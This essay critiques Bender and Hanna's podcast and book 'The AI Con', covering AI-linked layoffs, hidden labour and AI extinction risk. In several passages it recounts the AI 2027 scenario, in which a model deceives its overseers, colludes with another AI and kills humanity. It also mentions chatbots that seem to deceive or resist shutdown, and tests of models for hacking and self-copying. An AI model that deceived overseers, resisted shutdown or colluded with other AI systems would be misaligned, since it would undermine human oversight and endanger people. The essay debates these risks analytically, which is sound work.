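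Bender said Block wanted to "juice" its share price and was crediting AI for the layoffs. She added that "it's never true" that AI does the work of the people who go. Her explanation of Block's motives is a common suspicion. Bloomberg's *Dorsey’s 4,000 Job Cuts at Block Arouse Suspicions of AI-Washing* (2026) reported that the cuts came during an argument between people who fear that AI will destroy jobs and people who think companies are using that fear to disguise ordinary cost-cutting.

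Dorsey gives a different account. Burleigh (2026), in *Twitter cofounder Jack Dorsey breaks down his thought process*, reports that Dorsey worked out the "minimal number of people" needed to run the company. In *Jack Dorsey*, Sequoia Capital's interview with him and Botha, he says he has been feeling "existential dread" and optimism within the same hour. He may well be sincere, but the same calculation would have identified spare employees at any overstaffed company, with or without AI, so it doesn't show whether AI had made the jobs at Block unnecessary.

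Bender expects Block to have trouble maintaining its products, and small merchants to suffer when their payments don't go through. Hanna expects something like Twitter after Elon Musk bought it, with extra work falling on engineers whose visas tie them to their employer, and contractors filling the gaps. They gave no dates for these predictions, but checking on Block in a year or two would be a reasonable way to test their claims about layoffs.

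The lawsuit against Meta shows how AI can harm workers without replacing them. The 26 plaintiffs allege that Meta ranked its staff partly by their keyboard activity and use of AI tools, and didn't adjust the scores of people who had taken leave. Somebody on parental leave would therefore score lower, even if nobody at Meta intended to discriminate. Meta says that people made the decisions. Bender guessed that they had just looked at the ranking and approved it, though her only evidence was the complaint.

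She was more convincing about the money. In an internal memo, Meta's head of personnel had said the layoffs would help to "offset the other investments we're making". The plaintiffs say the company had just reported record revenue and planned to spend between $125 billion and $145 billion on AI in 2026, more than double the previous year's amount. On this account, Meta dismissed people to help pay for data centres, not because software could do their jobs.

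### The book

*The AI Con*, which Harper published in May 2025, develops this material into a sustained argument. Bender and Hanna start from the claim that "AI" is a marketing term for a collection of unrelated technologies. They argue that the marketing makes the products look more automatic than they are, which hides the people who label the data, moderate the output or step in when the machine gets stuck. They also argue that it gives employers and governments an excuse for worse jobs and services. A city that can't or won't pay for enough therapists, teachers or nurses can buy a chatbot instead and present it as progress. Bender and Hanna tell readers that AI won't take their jobs but will make them "shittier". Bender had used the same word in the nursing episode, when she predicted that nurses would end up cleaning up after the software.

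Several parts of the book cover topics from the show. The chapter on social services includes medicine, and Hanna told Mahon that she had spent a lot of time on Hippocratic's website while working on the book. The discussion of intelligence returns to the hosts' argument about IQ from their discussion of the "Sparks" paper, and the chapter on art, journalism and science covers a subject they first discussed on their fourth stream. A book also allows more time to check facts than the show does. In the nursing episode, for example, Hanna said that IBM's Watson had beaten Garry Kasparov at chess, and remembered that it was Deep Blue only after Bender doubted it.

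The hosts have continued to collect examples of hidden labour. In March 2026 their guest was Niamh McIntyre of the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, who had investigated gig workers in East Africa employed by Appen, a data-labelling company. Some of the workers had been helping the US military without knowing it. Bender and Hanna chose an Appen blog post on why AI must be "ethical and responsible" as their main text. It was one of their better choices, because McIntyre could compare the company's description of its work with what the workers had told her.

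The last chapter covers what readers can do, such as asking the same questions as the hosts. They can start with what goes into a system and what comes out, which Bender called "our standby questions" in the nursing episode. They can also ask what people can do if the system harms them. These questions are probably the most useful thing in the book, because readers can ask them without sharing any of Bender and Hanna's opinions. For example, a hospital manager who is enthusiastic about AI still needs to know what happens when it misses a drug interaction.

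Bender and Hanna also recommend ridicule, refusal and collective bargaining. Refusal is difficult for an employee whose boss insists on AI, but bargaining can make it possible. After the 2023 Hollywood writers' strike, the studios agreed not to require writers to use AI. Software companies have fewer unions, as Bender admitted in August, and Meta's employment contracts rule out class actions. In October 2026 the hosts invited JS Tan and Clarissa Redwine, who wrote a book about organising in the technology industry, to discuss what workers there can do. Hanna's Luddite Lab, which DAIR launched in the spring, supports workers who are organising against automation. Hanna also favours laws that would stop employers from defending an automated decision by saying that a person approved it. California's legislature passed a bill on automated management, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

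KQED introduced Bender and Hanna as "AI hype busters", and 404 Media asked them why ridicule works and what gives them hope. Interviews like these help sell a book, but the interviewers rarely challenge its argument much.

The book's age is a bigger problem. Bender and Hanna finished writing in late 2024, before Anthropic released Claude Code and before most of the progress that METR describes. The chapters on hidden labour and public services have aged much better than any part that relies on the tools working badly.

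### How a bad tool can cost people their jobs

An obvious objection to the book is that AI can't be both useless and a threat to jobs. If a chatbot can't do a nurse's work, the hospital will find out and keep the nurse.

The hosts reply that employers can cut staff and pay whether or not the tool works, and some employers have done so. In 2023, shortly after telephone helpline staff at the National Eating Disorders Association voted to form a union, the American charity announced that it would close the helpline. It had a chatbot called Tessa, which it said was not meant to replace the staff. The charity took Tessa offline after it gave users advice about losing weight, but the helpline workers still lost their jobs.

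The hosts' reply answers the objection about individual layoffs, but it explains a lasting fall in employment less well. A business that dismisses people it needs will eventually have to hire replacements or lose customers, and a rival that kept its staff should do better. Public services and charities face less of this pressure, because the people who rely on them often have nowhere else to go. The reply therefore works best for public services and charities, which the hosts care most about, and worst for software companies.

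The employment figures are mixed. "No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young..." (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026) found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. "Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people" (Banque de France, October 2026) found that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but found no discernible fall in total employment.

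Both findings would make sense if AI can now do a good deal of junior work, or if employers merely believe it can. A manager who has read enough essays like Dorsey's might stop hiring graduates because of them. Employment data can't easily separate the two explanations, because employers would post fewer vacancies in either case. METR's results make the first explanation much more plausible for programmers than it was when the hosts wrote their book, but they provide very little evidence about nurses.

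The hosts could accept all this without giving up much. If employers can cut jobs whether or not the tool works, the hosts' argument doesn't depend on the tool failing, and Bender didn't need to say "it's never true". Accepting it would also help them reach young people. "AI won't take your job" still looks about right for most people who have one, but it isn't much comfort to a 22-year-old looking for a first job in programming.

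## Artificial general intelligence, extinction and AI safety

Bender and Hanna don't believe that AI is likely to destroy humanity, and they treat people who say it might as part of the effort to sell AI. They argue this most fully in chapter six of *The AI Con*. *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism* (Bender, Hanna and Muldowney, 2026) quotes the chapter's central passage, which calls boosters and "doomers" "two sides of the same coin". Boosters promise that AI will cure cancer and doomers warn that it will kill everyone, but both expect a powerful machine that acts on its own.

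The rest of the argument is roughly as follows. Nobody has defined AGI well enough to say what would count as building it, and nothing shows that chatbots are turning into it. The belief that they are helps the companies, because a product that could end the world sounds very impressive. It also takes up politicians' time while people suffer from the AI that already exists, and it shifts blame from companies to machines.

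Bender and Hanna are partly wrong when they write that both camps think AI's development is inevitable and will be "ultimately beneficial, if we play our cards right". That describes Sam Altman fairly, but not Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls for an international ban. They would have little reason to campaign for a ban if they thought the technology was inevitable.

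The hosts made this argument well before the book. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a charity that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The notes to *A GPT-4 Fanfiction Novella* call the letter "criti-hype heavy". Its first footnote cited Bender's "stochastic parrots" paper as evidence of the risks from AI with "human-competitive intelligence", though she and her co-authors had argued nearly the opposite about intelligence.

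Elon Musk signed the letter and launched his own AI company a few months later, so it was reasonable to suspect his motives. But the first person to sign was Yoshua Bengio, a university researcher who was not selling a chatbot.

### AI 2027

On 21 April 2025 the hosts spent most of an episode on *AI 2027*, a website by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four others. It tells a month-by-month story in which a fictional American company, OpenBrain, trains a model called Agent-1 with 150 times as much computation as GPT-4 and uses it to speed up the company's research. Each model then helps to build the next. China steals Agent-2. By September 2027 OpenBrain has Agent-4, a superhuman AI researcher that is deceiving the people in charge of it.

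The story has two endings. In "Race", an oversight committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. Agent-4's successor makes a deal with a Chinese model, fills the world with robot factories and kills everyone with a biological weapon. In the other, OpenBrain brings in outside experts, who question isolated copies of Agent-4, catch them telling contradictory lies and build a safer model.

In *AGI*, Bender and Hanna (2025) object to this almost from the first line. Hanna saw no source for the huge increase in computation, and thought Microsoft and others were already cutting back on data centres. Her doubt now looks mistaken. According to the employees who are suing Meta, for example, the company's planned spending on AI for 2026 was more than double the previous year's.

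Bender then turned to a footnote in which Kokotajlo and his co-authors invite readers to replace "understands" with "behaves as if it understands", saying it makes no difference to the story. Bender said it matters a great deal whether people believe a chatbot's output or know that it is synthetic text. That is true for somebody asking for medical advice, but OpenBrain needs code that works, and code can work whether or not its author understood it.

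The story depends mostly on AI speeding up AI research. Hanna called it "bonkers" to think that such automated science has any bearing on how real science is done. METR, which measured models' time horizons, has since examined internal data from Anthropic. In "Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026" (November 2026), it estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. That is far short of Agent-4, and faster research doesn't produce a murderous machine by itself, but the hosts were wrong to laugh at this step.

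Bender and Hanna were much better on politics. In the story, 10,000 people march against AI in Washington in 2026. Hanna, who has studied protest movements, said that people protest about jobs, the economy and whatever else affects their lives, not about a technology in the abstract. She added that 10,000 is a small crowd for Washington. A listener pointed out that the word "union" never appears in the story. In November 2026 American voters rejected data centres in nearly every local ballot on them. Capital B reported in "Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects" (November 2026) that opponents were worried about utility bills, water and air pollution. These concerns fit Hanna's account of protest better than Kokotajlo's.

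Both hosts also found the treatment of China racist. In a section headed "China Wakes Up", Chinese leaders plan to steal OpenBrain's work, and footnotes explain that spies may be acting under coercion. Bender took the footnotes as a sign that the forecasters knew the section could look racist. She has a point, since China's main contribution to the story is theft, although industrial espionage is a plausible prediction.

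The hosts enjoyed the ending most, especially a footnote in which Agent-5 reflects that delaying space colonisation by a few years would lose only a sliver of the "light cone", the physics term for the region that anything starting from here could ever reach. Bender's explanation of the term on air was muddled, but her main point was good. The forecasters had imagined a mind far beyond their own and given it their own opinions about space. They could reply that almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources, but that would explain why Agent-5 wants the asteroids better than why it thinks like them.

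Bender also read out some of the forecasters' caveats. They wrote that their forecast was much less grounded after 2026, and that progress in 2027 might be up to five times slower or faster than in the story. Progress has been somewhat slower than they forecast. They expected AI agents to score 85 per cent on a standard programming test by mid-2025, but the best published scores at that time were about 75 per cent. At the end of 2025 they published a revised forecast with later dates.

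Kokotajlo and his colleagues had asked people who disagreed to say so publicly, so that everyone could check later who was right. "I don't wanna debate you, bro," said Hanna, and Bender said the hosts would ridicule the forecasters instead. The forecasters' predictions turned out partly wrong, but the hosts offered no forecast of their own to compare with them.

### Fan fiction and TESCREAL

The hosts often call texts like *AI 2027* "bad fan fiction". In *AI Doomerist Fandoms and Why We Call it Fan Fiction* (2025), Bender explained that she has nothing against actual fan fiction. People who write it borrow a world and characters that their readers already love, so they have less to explain. She thinks that *AI 2027* similarly borrows its world from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and others, and makes sense only to readers who know that world. By the end of the piece, she dropped "bad" because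 she isn't a fan and can't judge. She preferred "dishonest or disguised fan fiction".

"Disguised" isn't quite fair to *AI 2027*. Its forecasters call it a scenario, and they credit the blogger Scott Alexander with "the fun parts of the story", a line Bender had read out on the show. A better complaint is that a vivid story makes a long chain of guesses feel more likely than it is. If ten steps each have a 90 per cent chance of happening, given the ones before, the chance of all ten happening is about 35 per cent.

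Bender applies the same label to a 2024 Google DeepMind paper on "dangerous capabilities", which the hosts had discussed in episode 36 with Ali Alkhatib. The label fits this paper even less well. Google's researchers tested their Gemini models for skills such as persuasion, hacking and spreading copies of themselves, and reported some early warning signs but no strong dangerous capabilities. Bostrom may well have influenced the choice of tests. But the tests could have come out either way, and a company that wanted to advertise a terrifying machine would have hoped to find strong dangerous capabilities.

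Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Followers of the first four hope to use technology to transform humanity or spread it through space. Rationalists try to reason better, often with probabilities, and effective altruists try to do the most good with their money and time. Longtermists give great weight to people who might live in the far future. Gebru and Torres argue that these movements share members, funders and roots in eugenics, and that together they drive the pursuit of AGI.

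James Hughes and Eli Sennesh objected in *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL* (2023) that the acronym TESCREAL turns movements that disagree with one another into a single plot. Hughes is a left-wing transhumanist, so he has a stake in the matter, but he is also an example of the disagreement he describes. Many people in these movements do know and fund each other, as Gebru and Torres show. Those ties help explain why they talk about extinction so much, but don't establish whether they are right about it.

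The TESCREAL label is also easily extended to more people. In December 2025 Bender looked up LawZero, Bengio's research organisation, and found the Gates Foundation among its funders, alongside well-known supporters of AI safety. "I guess we now just have to know that Gates is also TESCREAL," she said. Hanna thought Gates was just very impressed by AI, which seems more likely.

### A score for AGI

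Bender was looking up LawZero because Bengio had co-written a paper that tried to define AGI. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety led the paper, and the other contributors included Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and Eric Schmidt, Google's former chairman. They define AGI as AI with the cognitive range and skill of a well-educated adult. They measure it by ten abilities, worth 10 per cent each, taken from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence. GPT-4 scores 27 per cent and GPT-5 scores 57 per cent.

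Hanna and Bender (2025) had complained for years that AGI had no proper definition, and they didn't like this one either. Their best objection is that psychologists have checked their tests on people, so a good score on a memory test may help predict how a person will do on other tasks, but nobody can assume the same for a program. One item asks for the number 40 to be added to a short list and the list reversed, which led Bender to conclude that her Python script was 1 per cent AGI. Another gives 1 per cent for a top mark in a school history exam, with some checks for memorisation, although study guides for the exam are widely available online. Bender also asked why speed should count for a tenth of the total. Under that rule, a machine that could do everything else, but extremely slowly, would fail.

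These are good reasons not to take 57 per cent literally. The hosts then discussed the theory's founders at length. Raymond Cattell invented a eugenic religion called Beyondism, and John Carroll signed the letter that had caused trouble for the "Sparks" paper. Hanna, who admitted getting this from Wikipedia, said that the founders hardly mattered, because ranking minds by a single number is a eugenic project whoever does it. This is a more serious argument than criticising the theory because of Cattell, but Hendrycks and his colleagues are ranking software, whereas eugenicists ranked people to decide who should have children.

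It isn't clear how much depends on the definition of AGI. Revolutions happen even though historians disagree about what counts as one. Someone who worries about an AI that can break into computers and copy itself can describe that worry without using the term AGI.

### Does a dangerous machine need a mind?

For their first show in front of an audience, in Brooklyn in April 2026, the hosts chose a Vox interview about Claude's constitution, known inside Anthropic as the "soul doc". Lawfare describes the constitution as an 80-page, 22,000-word document meant to guide Claude's behaviour and to tell the public what Claude is doing. The audience had to shout "mathy maths" whenever the hosts read out "model" and "ridicule as praxis" whenever they read out "soul", and was soon shouting constantly.

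In the interview, Amanda Askell, the philosopher who wrote most of the document, compared her work to teaching a gifted six-year-old to be good, and said she worried about Claude getting anxious when people were mean to it online. Hanna and Bender (2026), in *LIVE*, hated all of this. Bender repeated that a model contains only word patterns, and "nothing about what it is to be human". When Askell said that a company is responsible for what it puts out, Bender noticed that she hadn't said "accountable". Bender added that developing AI responsibly requires being willing to consider not releasing it, a criticism that would apply even if Claude had feelings.

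Askell also said that a model trained to see itself as a mere tool will behave like a person who sees himself that way, and might help anyone build a weapon. Bender said the jokes wrote themselves. But Askell's claim is a prediction about how training affects a model's output, and an experiment could test it.

Bender came close to accepting something similar. When a chatbot seems to deceive people or resist being shut down, she said, it is "definitely drawing on science fiction tropes" in its training data. But a program that is only imitating a science fiction villain can still do damage if a company has connected it to its email and servers.

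She had an answer of sorts four days later, in the episode on Bernie Sanders's panel about extinction. David Krueger, an AI researcher on the panel, said the danger came from "agents", not chatbots. Bender and Hanna were unimpressed, and Bender described agents as text machines connected to other programs, with "random actions" as the result. But agents that can finish a day's programming are not acting at random, even if they fail half the time. If they were, they would be a nuisance but would never carry out a plan.

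In a clip the hosts had played earlier in the episode, Tegmark invited the audience to visit Washington's zoo and see whether the smartest species was in the cages. He called this an experiment he had done with his three-year-old son, and the hosts and their guest, the policy researcher Nathalie Maréchal, rightly laughed. Bender replied that "plenty of viruses and bacteria" can kill us too. She meant that intelligence doesn't decide who dominates whom. But a virus has no mind, so her reply also gave a good reason to think a machine could be dangerous without one.

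None of this makes extinction likely. An AI would have to pursue a harmful goal for a long time and succeed despite people trying to stop it. The hosts could dispute each of those points, and sometimes do, but showing that an AI has no mind is not enough to refute them.

Maréchal objected instead that Sanders's panel put all the agency in an imaginary machine, whereas people discussing nuclear weapons never forget that people build and launch them. Hanna agreed that Krueger was "displacing accountability". This is a useful warning about how people talk, but it doesn't show that the danger is imaginary. An escaped tiger is dangerous even though its owner is responsible for it. Bender's doubt about an international treaty was weaker. She said that nuclear treaties bind governments, while this one would have governments promising to regulate companies. Governments did that in the Montreal Protocol,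 when they agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer.

### Are the warnings marketing?

Altman supplied the hosts' best evidence in the summer of 2026. On a podcast on 25 July, he said that "we are now, like, in the singularity", the point at which AI progress is supposed to run beyond human control or prediction (Riemer and Peter, 2026, *Sam Altman says we’re ‘in the singularity’ with AI*). He expected it to be "awesome for the world". Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed a security breach arising from one of its own safety tests. That breach and three later incidents at Anthropic fed the calls for government help to "pace the frontier", which CSIS's *Three More AI Hacking Incidents, and a Push to 'Pace the Frontier'* discusses. An expert cited in Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (2026) said the breach didn't prove Altman's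 claim.

Most companies would be embarrassed by a failure like this, but Altman was soon announcing that the future had arrived. It is a neat example of danger used as publicity. Bender and Hanna devoted their 3 August episode to it. The episode notes mock claims of "mathy maths combusting into consciousness", but Altman's remark, as quoted, was not about consciousness. Consciousness came up in a Guardian article by the philosopher William MacAskill, which they also discussed.

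Other events of 2026 are harder to explain as marketing, because they involve people who gave up jobs at leading AI companies and criticized them. In September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, the Center for AI Safety reported ("AISN #81", September 2026). David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, also left and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports ("OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns...", October 2026).

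The hosts' newsletter of 17 September complained about "yet another 'whistleblower'", probably meaning Coxon. Bender and colleagues wrote that policymakers were falling for "the narrative of Big Tech". A sincere warning can still make the product sound powerful, which is how criti-hype is supposed to work, so they could say that Coxon's motives don't matter. But if a company's boasts, its critics' warnings and its employees' resignations all count as advertising for it, nothing anyone says about the danger could count against the criti-hype theory.

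The hosts are also inconsistent about whether the people they criticize believe what they say. The same newsletter describes a subculture that "fervently believes" it is building a machine god. Two months later, the notes to the podcast's episode on the Democrats accused the party's leaders of getting closer to the tech industry and "'AI safety' grifters", a term for people who don't believe in what they are selling.

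The texts for that episode included a Politico report on Democrats' discussions of AI safety and an Anthropic blog post called "When AI Builds Itself". Two days after the recording, as Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, Hendrycks's organisation, the Center for AI Safety, published a statement calling it "not a safe AI company". The signatories, who included Tegmark, said Anthropic warned against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also criticised its decision in February to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. The Next Web (November 2026) reported this in "Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO". Hendrycks, Tegmark and Anthropic are all regular targets of the podcast's hosts.

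The podcast comes closest to a reply in its episode about Sanders. Maréchal acknowledged that effective altruists are "beefing with the tech right", but said that progressives who therefore team up with them are falling for the idea that the enemy of my enemy is my friend. She mentioned effective altruists' funding of congressional primaries, fellowships and think tanks. Bender said that neither side represents most people on the planet. This might well persuade a progressive politician, but it is a different argument from the book's. If effective altruists are fighting the companies, the two can't also be two sides of the same coin, though effective altruists may still be bad allies or simply mistaken.

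Another complaint is that talk of extinction is a distraction. Hanna was frustrated that Sanders mentioned data centres and workers' rights in passing and then went back to extinction. In the book, she and Bender discuss one of the AI forums that Senator Chuck Schumer held in 2023, where he asked the guests for their "p(doom)", or how likely they thought a catastrophe was. By Bender's own count, this was one of nine forums.

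In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the idea by showing headlines about AI to more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. People who read about catastrophe became more worried about it, but no less worried about bias or misinformation, which concerned them more in any case. The hosts may still be right that talk of catastrophe distracts Congress, because a senator's time is more limited than the number of issues a voter can worry about. They would need to show which hearing or bill on present harms was displaced.
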